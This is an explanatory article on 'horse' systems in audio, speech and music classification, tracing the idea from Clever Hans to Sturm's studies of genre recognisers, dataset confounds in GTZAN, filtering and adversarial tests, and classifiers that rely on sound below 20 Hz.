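# Horse systems in audio, speech and music classification

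## What a horse system is and how audio classifiers are scored

In machine listening, the branch of computing that extracts information from sound, a "horse" is a system that appears to solve a problem but gets its score from cues irrelevant to that problem. A cue is any property of a recording that helps predict its label. For example, a program may seem to recognise fake speech when it only measures the silence before the first word. Researchers have found horses among programs that sort music by genre, detect synthetic voices or AI-generated songs, and diagnose illness from coughs and speech. These systems did well on their fields' standard tests but badly on recordings that lacked the cue. The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic.

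### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who showed the horse to large crowds in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery, and Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst took over the inquiry.

The tests in Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907, first examined whether Hans could answer correctly when the questioner did not know the answer. When nobody present could see the numeral on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answers. Hans was also reputed to know music, but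 in 20 hearing tests without a knowing questioner he gave one correct reply, to a note whose number was three, which he tended to tap whatever the question.

The answer therefore came from the questioner. Von Osten thought Hans heard it, even when the question was spoken only inwardly, and gave demonstrations with ear-muffs and a covered mouth to prove it. Pfungst repeated them and kept getting correct answers when the horse supposedly could not hear. He then fitted large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 questions right when he could not see the questioner, compared with 89% of 56 when he could, still wearing the blinders. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been unclear. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen round the edge, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Anyone who counted these doubtful trials as "unseen", as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans was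 right more than half the time without seeing the questioner.

The cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unknowingly jerked their heads up at the right tap. Pfungst finally gave the cue on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Another 26 trials of this sort had the same result.

Much of this design also works for testing machines. The investigator makes an intervention, which means changing one factor and leaving the rest alone. In this case, the investigator hides the suspected cue and checks whether the score changes. In the control trials, the horse wore blinders but could still see the questioner. These trials showed that the blinders themselves did not cause the failures, so the missing cue must have. An investigator who filters or edits a recording needs to run the same check.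 The small blinders also showed that a cue can seem not to matter when it is only partly hidden.

### Sturm's definition

Bob Sturm, a researcher in music information retrieval (MIR), took the term from this episode in *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"* (2014). MIR is the field that builds software to describe and search music. In *On horses in MIR*, a post to a conference forum the same year, Sturm quoted the definition of a horse as a system "appearing capable of a remarkable human feat", such as recognising the genre of a recording, "but actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)".

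A system must meet two conditions to be a horse. First, people must credit it with an ability because of its score, so a tempo meter sold as a tempo meter is not a horse. Second, the score must come from cues that are irrelevant to that ability. Whether the score is high or low does not determine whether the system is a horse. People can disagree about which cues are irrelevant, as with a dance-style recogniser that relies on tempo. Sturm adds that the word is not an insult, because a horse may work perfectly well if its user's needs allow it to rely on the confounded cue.

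In *The "Horse" Inside* (2016), Sturm observes that researchers by and large treat agreement with a dataset's labels, its ground truth, as evidence of musical knowledge. Hans's audiences made the same inference from his correct taps. Horses can go unnoticed for years because researchers accept this inference. As evidence against it, Sturm and Flexer point out in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (2023) that slight changes to the audio that should not alter the right answer can make high-scoring systems useless. Other branches of machine learning call the same failure "shortcut learning" or the "Clever Hans effect", and Delzer and Bender complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) that researchers who use one name seldom cite work that uses another.

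### From waveform to label

A digital recording is a list of numbers called the waveform. Each number gives the air pressure at the microphone at one instant, and the sampling rate is how many of these numbers there are per second. The system that Sturm analyzed in 2016 took ten seconds of music at 22,050 samples per second, so its entire input was 220,500 numbers. The sampling rate also limits how high a pitch can be recorded, because a recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, which is 8 kHz for speech sampled at 16 kHz.

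Most classifiers start from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other, rather than from the raw waveform. Software makes a spectrogram by cutting the waveform into overlapping frames of 10 to 30 milliseconds, computing the strength of each frequency in each frame with a Fourier transform, and stacking the results side by side (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*). Many systems then rescale the frequency axis to resemble human hearing. The usual formula converts a frequency f in hertz to 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700) "mels". The first 1,000 Hz take up about 1,000 mels, and the step from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up only about 140, so the rescaled spectrogram has much less room for high frequencies.

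Older systems next reduced the spectrogram to hand-made features, such as a dozen or so coefficients that describe the rough shape of the spectrum. Newer ones pass it through a neural network already trained on a large body of other audio, which turns the recording into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. A classifier then computes a score for each possible label from the features or the embedding, and the system picks one by applying a threshold or comparing scores. Speech systems often begin with voice activity detection, which marks where somebody is speaking so that later steps can treat the rest differently or discard it.

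Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels of the training recordings, but it doesn't specify which property of the sound the classifier should use to match them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists this as the first reason models come to rely on shortcuts. It adds that trained models tend to use whichever predictive cue is easier to learn or less noisy.

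### What a recording holds besides its content

Audio contains many such cues, and the microphone alone leaves a strong one. In *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) played the same tracks through one loudspeaker to 20 smartphone models in an echo-free room, so that only the phones could differ. They evened out the loudness and trained a classifier to name the phone. It was almost 100% accurate on clean speech from speakers absent from the training data at a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, and up to 92% accurate at 16 kHz, where guessing would give 5%. Two of the phones recorded nothing above 8 kHz. Another muted every moment without speech, apparently because of built-in voice activity detection. If a clinic recorded its patients on one of these phones and its healthy volunteers on another, a classifier could separate the two groups without using anything about the disease.

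Recordings also carry traces of the room, because the microphone picks up reflections along with the original sound. A simple model treats the recording as the original sound convolved with the room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a single click. *EnvId* (2024) belongs to a line of forensic work that identifies where a recording was made from this pattern. *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations* (2026), however, found that embeddings hold less information about the room, such as its volume and shape, than about the source of the sound. This offers little protection against horse systems, because a classifier can tell one room from another without measuring the volume of either.

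Recording and processing also leave traces in an audio file. Codecs, the methods that compress audio for storage or streaming, discard detail in characteristic ways. In *Tracing the Origins* (2026), a classifier told apart four bitrates of the AAC and Vorbis codecs with over 99% accuracy, though it often confused the two highest bitrates of MP3 and Opus. The recorder's gain and the speaker's distance from the microphone affect how loud the recording is. Editors trim the silence at the start of some clips and leave it on others. Even when nobody is speaking, a recording contains room hum and microphone hiss. Converting an 8 kHz telephone recording to a higher sampling rate does not restore the missing upper half of its spectrum, and the gap is easy to detect.

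Embeddings retain information about the recording. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) tested three kinds of embedding meant to capture who is talking. All three could also be used to identify which of six handsets had made the recording, with accuracy far above the 16.7% expected by chance. In *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (2026), every pretrained model in the comparison grouped clips of ship noise mainly by the recording they came from.

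### Accuracy, equal error rate and ROC-AUC

Suppose a fake-speech detector gives each of ten recordings, five fake and five genuine, a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means "more likely fake".

| Ground truth | Scores |
|---|---|
| Fake | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Genuine | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |

Accuracy is the share of recordings that receive the right label, and it requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the fake scored 0.30 and wrongly flags the genuine recording scored 0.70, so eight of ten labels are right and accuracy is 80%. At 0.75, accuracy is still 80%, but both errors are missed fakes. Accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. It can also be misleadingly high when one class is rare. In a collection with 90 genuine recordings and 10 fakes, a program that always answers "genuine" scores 90%.

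The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. At any threshold between 0.40 and 0.60, the detector accepts one fake in five and rejects one genuine recording in five, so its EER is 20%. A lower EER is better, and 50% is chance.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case, here a fake, has a higher score than a random negative one. Five fakes and five genuine recordings make 25 pairs. The fakes at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore all five genuine recordings, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and the one at 0.30 outscores three. The ROC-AUC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

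All three figures depend only on the scores and the labels, so they don't measure how the system arrived at the scores.

### Why a random test set does not expose a confounder

Because a system can memorise its training examples, researchers score it on recordings kept out of training, usually by splitting one collection at random. This detects memorisation but not confounders, which are factors other than the property of interest that correlate with the label in the data.

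In an invented collection of 1,000 coughs, half come from ill people and half from healthy people. The researchers recorded 90% of the ill people in a hospital ward and 10% at home, and did the reverse for the healthy people. A random fifth serves as the test set, with about 100 ill people, 90 of them recorded in the ward, and 100 healthy people, 10 of them recorded in the ward. One classifier uses only the sound of the room, answering "ill" for every ward recording and "healthy" for every home recording. It gets 180 of 200 right, or 90%. Another uses a real sign of disease in the cough that gives the right answer for three in four people in either place, so it gets 150 right, or 75%. Both do better than guessing, but the first scores higher on every measure, with an EER of 10% against 25% and a ROC-AUC of 0.90 against 0.75.

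Giving one classifier both cues does not help either. A ward recording is nine times as likely to come from an ill person as from a healthy one, and a healthy-sounding cough cuts those odds only by a factor of three. If the two cues are otherwise independent, the odds still favour illness by three to one. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible will therefore answer according to the room whenever the two cues disagree, so its yes-or-no answers will be the same as those of a classifier that ignores the cough.

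Repeating the random split gives about 90% again, and collecting more coughs in the same way only makes that estimate more precise. But on a test set where half of each group had coughed in the ward, the room classifier would get 100 of 200 right, which is chance, and the cough classifier would still get 150.

The effect can be large in practice. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, trained classifiers to recognise types of vessel from underwater sound. With a random split of VTUAD, a popular dataset, segments from the same ship landed in both the training and test sets, and accuracy was 0.888. When they kept each ship in only one set, accuracy fell to 0.416. On another dataset, DeepShip, it fell from 0.710 to 0.588. Part of the VTUAD drop may reflect poor data rather than a shortcut. The version they used has only five tankers, too few for a classifier to learn much about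 what tankers have in common, and the random split hid this problem too.

The same leak occurs wherever one source yields many clips. *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on drone detection, explains that a classifier can estimate the probability of a label given the recording session instead of given the sound, as it should. In music, Algarra et al. (2019) note that having the same artists or albums in both the training and test sets inflates scores, and that researchers have used "artist filters" to counter this since 2005.

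Keeping each ship, session or artist on one side of the split removes the cues that identify individual ones, but it leaves any confounder that runs through the whole collection. In the invented cough data, the room classifier would still score 90% if researchers kept each person on one side. In the discussion under Sturm's forum post, Thibault Langlois blamed the datasets for most of the trouble and proposed training on one large collection and testing on another. A system that passes such a test is less likely to be a horse if the second collection lacks the first one's confounder. The room classifier could easily score 90% again on data from a second hospital that also recorded its patients in a ward and its healthy volunteers at home.

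## Genre recognisers that change their answer when the sound is filtered

Much of the early work on horses concerned music genre recognition, which means labelling a recording as blues, disco or metal, for example, from its sound. Sturm surveyed 467 published works on the task and found that 82% used classification accuracy as a measure of success. GTZAN, the most used public dataset, appeared in 100 of the works. It holds 1,000 excerpts of 30 seconds each, with 100 each of Blues, Classical, Country, Disco, Hip hop, Jazz, Metal, Pop, Reggae and Rock. George Tzanetakis, who compiled it, and Perry Cook reached 61% accuracy on it in 2002. Later systems reached 83%, and a few papers reported more than 90%. These scores are dated, and are of interest now mainly because of what researchers found about how the systems achieved them.

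### What GTZAN contains

GTZAN came without a list of titles and artists. Sturm (2013) reconstructed one in *The GTZAN dataset*. Software identified about 600 excerpts by matching them against a database of more than 30 million songs, and Sturm identified most of the rest by hand, leaving 81 unknown. The list revealed several kinds of fault in the dataset.

| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
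| Exact repetition | 50 | Thirteen Coleman Hawkins excerpts each appear twice in Jazz |
| Repetition of a recording that audio matching missed | 21 | Six pairs in Hip hop |
| Another version of the same song | 13 | "Rhapsody in Blue" played by two orchestras |
| Mislabelled excerpt | 93 | "Rapper's Delight" in Disco |
| Distorted or damaged file | 15 listed | A Reggae excerpt whose last 25 seconds are useless |

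Mislabelling is partly a matter of judgement. Sturm compared the tags that last.fm listeners had given each song or artist with the most common tags in each category. He counted an excerpt as mislabelled if its tags had too little in common with its own category or too much in common with another. A perfect genre recogniser would score only about 94.5% on GTZAN by this standard, because its correct answers would not match the wrong labels, so a system with a higher score might be worse at recognising genre.

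GTZAN contains at most 329 artists. All 100 Blues excerpts come from nine of them, and more than a third of the Reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley. Few users of the dataset seem to have noticed this repetition. Apart from Sturm's own papers and one that cited them, only five of the 100 works gave any sign that somebody had listened to the excerpts, and one of those five reported the impression that no artist appeared twice.

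### The artist effect

If Bob Marley is in both the training set and the test set, a system can label a test excerpt "Reggae" by matching Marley's voice or band. Songs from one album often also share a studio, an engineer and mastering, the final adjustment of loudness and tonal balance. Researchers call the resulting rise in scores the artist effect or album effect. In 2005 Pampalk, Flexer and Widmer recommended the artist filter, which puts all of an artist's recordings in either the training set or the test set. None of the GTZAN scores that Sturm collected came from a test with a full artist filter.

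Sturm tested five systems on GTZAN, first splitting the dataset into random halves and then into halves that shared no artists. Every system's accuracy was lower with the second split, by 7 to 25 percentage points. One of the best systems lost 22 points, more than a quarter of its score. Its F-score for Blues, which accounts for both missed excerpts and false alarms, fell by 77%. Removing the repeated excerpts from the random halves made little difference except to a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose accuracy fell from about 63% to 60%. This classifier labels each excerpt like the most similar training examples, so it benefits directly from an identical copy.

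A system called MAPsCAT was significantly better than three simple classifiers on random halves of GTZAN, but with the artist filter it was no longer significantly better than two of them. A ranking based on the random split would therefore have misled anyone choosing between these systems. These results contradicted reviewers of the work, who had argued that GTZAN scores remained comparable because every system faced the same faults.

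Artist cues may not explain the whole drop. A system trained on half of GTZAN's nine blues artists is exposed to less of the variety of blues, so even one that relied on relevant properties could do worse on the other half. Sturm limited this problem by putting both Delta blues and zydeco, a dance music from Louisiana, in each half. The artist filter also does not remove cues shared by a whole category, and the next experiments looked for signs of these.

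### The 2012 experiments

In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) rebuilt two of the best systems of the time. AdaBFFs takes a weighted vote among 2,500 simple rules, each comparing one property of the sound with a threshold. SRCAM measures how the energy in each frequency band fluctuates over time, tries to reconstruct that pattern from a few training excerpts, and chooses the genre whose excerpts reconstruct it best. Their mean accuracies on GTZAN were 77.6% and 82.0%, without an artist filter.

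Sturm first looked at individual mistakes. Each system labelled every excerpt ten times, after training on a different part of GTZAN each time. AdaBFFs gave the same wrong label all ten times to 10 of the 100 Disco excerpts, and SRCAM did so to 12. Some of these errors were excusable, such as mislabelling a 1991 Latoya Jackson song that has little to do with disco. Others were much stranger. AdaBFFs always labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as Rock, and SRCAM always labelled "Kung Fu Fighting" as Hip hop and "Funkytown" as Reggae. AdaBFFs also always labelled the Beach Boys' "Good Vibrations" as Disco.

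A system with 80% accuracy still makes many mistakes, and some could be on excerpts whose genre people disagree about. In a later experiment, Sturm therefore asked 24 people to choose between the dataset's label and a system's persistent wrong one, without telling them which was which. Of 30 such errors that three systems made on Disco excerpts, there were only three where most listeners preferred the system's label. Ambiguity about genre thus explains few of these errors. The errors don't show which cue produced them, or how the systems got the other excerpts right.

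In the second experiment, Sturm split each recording into 94 frequency bands from 110 Hz to about 9 kHz, switched some of them off, and recombined the rest with everything below 110 Hz. People can recognise these ten genres on AM or FM radio, so a genre recogniser should tolerate such a change in tonal balance. Both systems correctly labelled the original of "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, as Country. Depending on which bands were off, AdaBFFs gave it each of the ten labels and SRCAM gave it eight of them. Most of the bands were still on when AdaBFFs called it Disco, Pop, Reggae or Rock. The systems behaved similarly with songs by Megadeth and Bel Biv DeVoe and with a Blues excerpt from GTZAN itself.

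This test doesn't depend on GTZAN's labels being right, because it compares a system's answers to the same song before and after filtering. It does depend on the filtered song still sounding like Western swing. Sturm listened and judged that no person would confuse the genres in this way, but did not run a formal listening test on the filtered versions. Sturm also described the changes as often minor, rather than always minor.

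In Sturm's third experiment, a program made 30-second mixes by combining four loops chosen at random from the 1,198 that came with Apple's GarageBand software. It kept a mix if a system assigned it to a genre with very high confidence, which happened for about one mix in five. Sturm then played 20 of these mixes, one per genre from each system, to 20 people who had all first identified the genres of ten real excerpts without a mistake. On average, listeners chose the system's genre for 1.85 of the 20 mixes, where guessing would give 2, and the best listener matched 4. The mix that SRCAM had scored as typical Reggae contained a loud banjo, and 90% of listeners called it Country.

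Critics could object that these mixes are not real music and that unfamiliar real songs would be a fairer test. Sturm replied that more songs would be like giving Clever Hans more sums, whereas the mixes were like asking him "What sums make 5?" The comparison is only partly convincing, because a system can separate real recordings by relevant properties and still accept a strange mix that has a few of them. The listening test is good evidence that the systems' criteria differ from people's, but weaker evidence that the criteria are irrelevant to genre.

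### Inflation and deflation

In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, Sturm (2014) turned the filtering experiment into a general test. The test uses irrelevant transformations, changes to a recording that should not change the right answer. Here, these are mild filters that boost or cut each frequency by a fixed amount throughout the recording, like the tone controls on a stereo. The investigator searches for filters that lower the system's score to chance (deflation) and for filters that raise it to near perfection (inflation).

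Deflation works as follows:

1. The investigator runs the trained system on the test set and finds the recordings that it labels correctly.
2. The investigator creates a random mild filter and applies it to all of these recordings.
3. The system labels the filtered versions.
4. Wherever the system is now wrong, the filtered version replaces the original in the test set. The other recordings stay as they were.
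5. The investigator repeats the process with new filters until the score is no better than random labelling would give.

Inflation starts from the recordings that the system mislabels and keeps the filtered versions that it labels correctly. The system and the ground truth stay the same throughout.

Sturm applied the method to three leading systems and concluded that they earned excellent scores "in spite of not using musical knowledge". *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) reports that the systems came from three different music datasets, and that random mild filtering could both raise their scores to perfect and lower them to chance. Sturm also found filters that made each system apply every one of its labels to the same recordings. In *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, a plain-language account of this work, Sturm says it is hard to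 hear much difference between versions of the filtered classical and country pieces.

Inflation suggests that the filters didn't simply ruin the recordings, because filters from the same family also corrected the systems' mistakes. But the search makes a high score easier to reach than it looks. If a system picked one of ten labels at random for each new filter, then after 44 filters it would have given the right label at least once for 99% of the recordings, and the search would have kept those versions. A perfect score after inflation therefore shows that the answers change with the filter, but not that the filters restored any information about genre.

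Deflation can exaggerate in the same way. If each random filter spoiled 5% of the right answers, independently of the others, at least one of 45 filters would spoil about 90% of them. A system that tolerates 19 filters out of 20 could then score no better than chance. To interpret a deflated score, a reader needs to know how many filters the investigator tried and how the system scores with random filters that were not selected for their effect. A score of 80% with unselected filters would suggest that filtering occasionally makes the system fail, whereas 20% would mean that almost any change in tonal balance does.

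Listeners who don't know the system's answers should also confirm that the selected recordings have kept their genre. The investigator should then pass recordings through the filtering software with every band at its original strength, because the processing itself could leave traces. This serves the same purpose as letting Clever Hans see the questioner while he wore blinders. Sturm's filters make this second check easy because they can split a recording into bands and reassemble it almost exactly.

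An investigator also has to argue that a transformation is irrelevant to the task. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, shifted the pitch of recordings to test whether a deep genre classifier depended on tuning frequency, the reference pitch to which musicians tune. They treat tuning as an irrelevant confounder and describe a potential dependency on it. A small shift in tuning shouldn't change a recording's genre, but pitch-shifting software can alter the character of voices and instruments, so the processing needs the same checks as a filter.

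### Deep networks

The systems of 2012 used hand-made features, and some researchers argued that deep neural networks would better capture musical content because they learn their own features. Kereliuk and colleagues trained two kinds of network, using GTZAN and the Latin Music Database, a private collection of 3,229 tracks in ten categories. One network labelled each 46-millisecond frame separately and combined the results. The other, a convolutional network, examined about 2.35 seconds at a time. On GTZAN, the score of a system built on the frame-by-frame network fell from 81% to 49% when the team removed faulty files and kept the same artist from appearing in both the training and test data.

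They then replaced the random search for filters with an "adversary", an algorithm of the kind other researchers had built for image recognition. It starts with a recording and a target label, uses the network's internal settings to calculate which small changes to the spectrogram would most increase the network's confidence in that label, and makes those changes. Because the frames of a spectrogram overlap, most altered spectrograms correspond to no possible sound, so the adversary then finds a nearby one that a real waveform could produce. If the total change is too large, the adversary shrinks it. In the main experiment, it repeated these steps up to 100 times to reach 90% confidence in the target label, while keeping the recording's energy at least about 32 times that of the change.

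When the adversary chose target labels at random, the system that had scored 49% on GTZAN fell to chance. Its final decision came from a separate classifier that used the network's internal features, and the adversary had no information about that classifier. The convolutional network on the Latin Music Database fell less, from 63% to 41%. For nine pieces of music, including the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses", the adversary could make the GTZAN network give almost any of the ten labels with at least 90% confidence. On average, the original music had about 480 times the energy of the change. Listeners can hear these changes, but Kereliuk and colleagues describe the distortion as very minor and report that pitch, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same.

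They also tried to repair the networks by adding altered recordings to the training data. This experiment used the Latin Music Database, and the adversary always aimed for a wrong answer and could make changes of any size. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio between the recording and the change, so a higher figure means a smaller change.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy against the adversary | Mean signal-to-noise ratio |
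|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-by-frame | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Frame-by-frame, with altered recordings in training | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, with altered recordings in training | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

The extra training lowered ordinary accuracy and gave almost no protection. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that so many alterations are possible that a network can't learn from a small number of them. They also used a quicker, one-step method to make the training examples, so a stronger method might have worked better.

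At 37.8 dB in the last column, the recording has about 6,000 times the energy of the change, and it is hard to see how so small a change could affect the genre. At 9.6 dB, the recording has only about nine times the energy. The alterations were no longer slight, so the convolutional network's errors in this experiment are much weaker evidence of a horse.

### Worst cases, distribution shift and scores by any means

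Both search methods look for failures, so their scores show worst cases and don't estimate how often a system would fail on ordinary recordings. Such filters may be rare enough in normal use that the system still works satisfactorily. The calculated changes are especially unlikely to occur by accident, since the adversary needs the network's internal settings to find them. Random filters are better evidence about ordinary use because they resemble changes that audio equipment makes and can be found using only the system's answers.

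A related objection is that the systems were trained on unfiltered music and then tested on filtered music. Almost any machine-learning system does worse when its inputs differ from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift, and the usual remedy is to train on more varied data. Sturm anticipated this proposal in 2012, noting that every recording has already passed through some filter, so there is no clear unfiltered original, and somebody would have to decide which filters to add and how many. Sturm also doubted that training on filtered copies would teach a system more about genre.

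That doubt is reasonable but untested in these experiments. Training on filtered copies might well make a system less sensitive to tonal balance and make it rely on something else. The failed attempt to repair the deep networks doesn't settle this, because it used calculated changes instead of ordinary filters. But distribution shift doesn't explain the original failures well. Tzanetakis deliberately included recordings of varied fidelity in GTZAN, so the systems had trained on music with many tonal balances. If they had learned to recognise genre across that variety, a mild filter should have made little difference.

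Some researchers gave a more general defence, that a system should reproduce the labels "by any means". On this view, any property that predicts the label is relevant. Kereliuk and colleagues answer that this argument becomes circular, since it uses the high score to prove that the system has relevant knowledge, then uses that knowledge to explain the high score. The view also makes comparisons doubtful, because two systems with similar scores may be solving different problems. And a system that describes music in ways its users don't recognise will do little to help them find it.

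A score far above chance also does not show that a system recognises genre. The probability of reaching the deep network's 49% on GTZAN by guessing is below 10⁻⁶², but a system that relies on a confounder also beats guessing.

Sturm and Flexer write that attacks of this kind can reveal what a system relies on, and the filter experiments partly do so. When a system changes its label for a song whose music has stayed the same, its answer must depend on the tonal balance of the recording. This undermines the claim that a high score shows an ability to recognise genre. It doesn't establish how much of the original score came from tonal balance, because a system might use rhythm or instrumentation for most recordings and still change its label when a well-chosen filter is applied. Kereliuk and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their networks used irrelevant characteristics of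 the Latin Music Database.

To attribute a score to a cue, researchers have to target that one suspected cue in every recording, much as Pfungst used blinders on the horse. The calculated changes were largest at high frequencies, which made high-frequency sound one candidate. Later researchers instead used this kind of test on a specific cue in bass too low to hear.

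## Genre recognisers that use sound too low to hear

In 2016, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar investigated why one family of genre recognisers scored so well on GTZAN (*Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*). They found that the systems responded to sound below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing. They first read the software, then changed one part of the experiment at a time. Their last step is open to an objection that later results help to assess.

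### Scattering features

The systems in *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (Andén and Mallat, 2013) use the scattering transform, a stack of band filters. The first layer splits a recording into narrow frequency bands, eight per octave, and averages the strength of each band over windows of about three-quarters of a second. The result is close to a mel spectrogram. Averaging over such a long window loses quick changes, such as the attack of a drum. The second layer recovers some of them by passing the changing strength of each band through another set of filters, which measure how fast it fluctuates. A third layer repeats the process. All these filters are fixed in advance, so only the final classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), is trained. It labels each window separately, and the excerpt is assigned the most common label.

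The first layer alone gave 80.9% accuracy on GTZAN, and adding the second raised this to 89.3%. The best version also applied filters across the frequency axis and combined two filter widths. It reached 91.4%, compared with 90.6% for the best earlier system. Andén and Mallat themselves warned that GTZAN's statistical problems probably made it unsuitable for judging further refinements.

### Reading the feature extractor

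Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues began with Andén and Mallat's code. The first layer has 85 filters, so it turns each window into 85 numbers, or dimensions, 12 of which come from bands centred below 20 Hz. The second layer brings the total to 747 dimensions, 23 of them from such bands, and the SVM receives all 747.

This narrowed the search considerably. For comparison, *A Critical Look at the Music Classification Experiment Pipeline* (Rodríguez-Algarra, 2020) also applied Sturm's deflation test to these systems. Thirty rounds of mild random filtering cut the first-layer system's accuracy from 79% to 32% and the two-layer system's from 88% to 58%. The test confirmed that the balance between bands mattered, but it needed a lot of computation and didn't identify a specific band.

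However, the code only shows what information could reach the classifier. GTZAN's recordings might have contained nothing useful below 20 Hz, or the SVM might have learned not to use those frequencies.

### Changing the split and the classifier

The next step was to measure the effect of GTZAN's known faults, because any new cue might otherwise be the artist effect in another form. The team compared two ways of dividing the data. The random split put 75% of each genre in the training set. The curated split left out 70 repeated or distorted excerpts and kept each artist on one side, with 640 excerpts for training and 290 for testing. The first-layer system scored 79.2% on the random split and 55.0% on the curated one. (These scores average the accuracy for each genre, since the curated split has unequal numbers per genre.)

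The team also extracted the main patterns of variation in each of the two training sets, and one pattern differed noticeably between the sets in the dimensions below 20 Hz. This is weak evidence by itself, since that pattern accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

An SVM compares whole vectors, so it is hard to tell which dimensions determine its output. The team therefore replaced it with a decision tree, which tests one dimension at a time against a threshold. With all 85 dimensions, the tree scored 71.6% on the random split and 42.4% on the curated split. They also trained a tree on only the 12 dimensions from below 20 Hz. It scored 60.4% on the random split, almost the same as Tzanetakis and Cook's 61% from 2002. On the curated split it scored 22.5%, where guessing would give 10%.

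Rodríguez-Algarra's thesis gives 39.4% for that last result, although its other figures for these experiments match the paper's. Accuracy falls a long way on either figure, but 22.5% would mean that sound below 20 Hz mostly helps to identify particular artists or recordings, while 39.4% would mean that it also carries a good deal of information common to whole genres.

### Filtering the test recordings

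The tree earned a respectable score on the random split using only inaudible sound, but the SVMs had 73 or more other dimensions available and might not have relied on that sound. To find out, the team applied a high-pass filter, which weakens low frequencies, to the test recordings without retraining the SVMs. The filter reduced everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, to a thousandth of its energy or less. The team heard no difference between the original and filtered recordings.

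| Features | Random split | Curated split | Random split, high-pass test audio | Curated split, high-pass test audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 78.0% | 53.3% | 39.2% | 30.1% |
| First layer | 79.2% | 55.0% | 31.6% | 22.4% |
| First two layers | 88.0% | 66.5% | 50.8% | 44.5% |
| First three layers | 83.6% | 68.3% | 64.8% | 53.2% |
| Two layers, with filters across frequency | 87.2% | 68.5% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
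| The same, with two filter widths | 85.6% | 68.6% | 64.8% | 44.5% |

Every system lost accuracy, and the first-layer system lost 47.6 points on the random split. However, the filter was a fifth-order Butterworth, which has a gradual slope. To weaken sound at 20 Hz by 30 decibels in a single pass, such a filter has to start cutting at about 40 Hz, and it weakens sound at 30 Hz by about 13 decibels. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from weakening very deep bass that people can hear on good equipment, even though the team noticed no change. A later experiment used a much steeper filter.

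The table also shows that the effects of the split and the filter depend on each other. For the two-layer system, the curated split alone lowered the score by 21.5 points and the filter alone lowered it by 37.2. Together they lowered it by 43.5 points, less than the 58.7 expected if the losses simply added up. This is probably because an artist's recordings often share low-frequency noise, so the curated split removes part of what the filter removes. The overlap is only partial, since the filter still lowered the first-layer system's score by 32.5 points on the curated split. With first-layer features, the system recognised more of the Classical excerpts after the change of split but fewer after filtering, and the reverse was true for Country.

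The system in the last row is an exception, because its combined loss was slightly larger than the sum of its separate losses. Each figure comes from a single split, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

### Why deeper features lost less

The systems with more layers lost less accuracy, partly because of how the software computes the second layer. It divides each second-layer value, S₂, by the first-layer value for the same band, S₁. If a filter multiplies the strength of a band by g, both values are multiplied by g, and the ratio stays the same:

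(g × S₂) / (g × S₁) = S₂ / S₁

Andén and Mallat showed that this holds approximately when the filter treats all frequencies within a band about equally. A steep cut near 20 Hz meets that condition only roughly. The share of affected dimensions is also smaller, 23 of 747 rather than 12 of 85.

The smaller loss is poor evidence that the deeper systems had learned more about genre, because a system could keep using sound fluctuations below 20 Hz after filtering if the filter left enough of them to measure.

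### Would retraining change the answer?

The objection about distribution shift applies here too, since training on unfiltered audio and testing on filtered audio could lower the score even if the missing sound had been of little use. The results on the curated split give some reason to suspect this. The tree scored only 22.5% there using the dimensions below 20 Hz, yet filtering out the same frequencies lowered the first-layer SVM's score by 32.5 points. That is a large drop from removing a weak cue, although the thesis's figure of 39.4% would make it less surprising.

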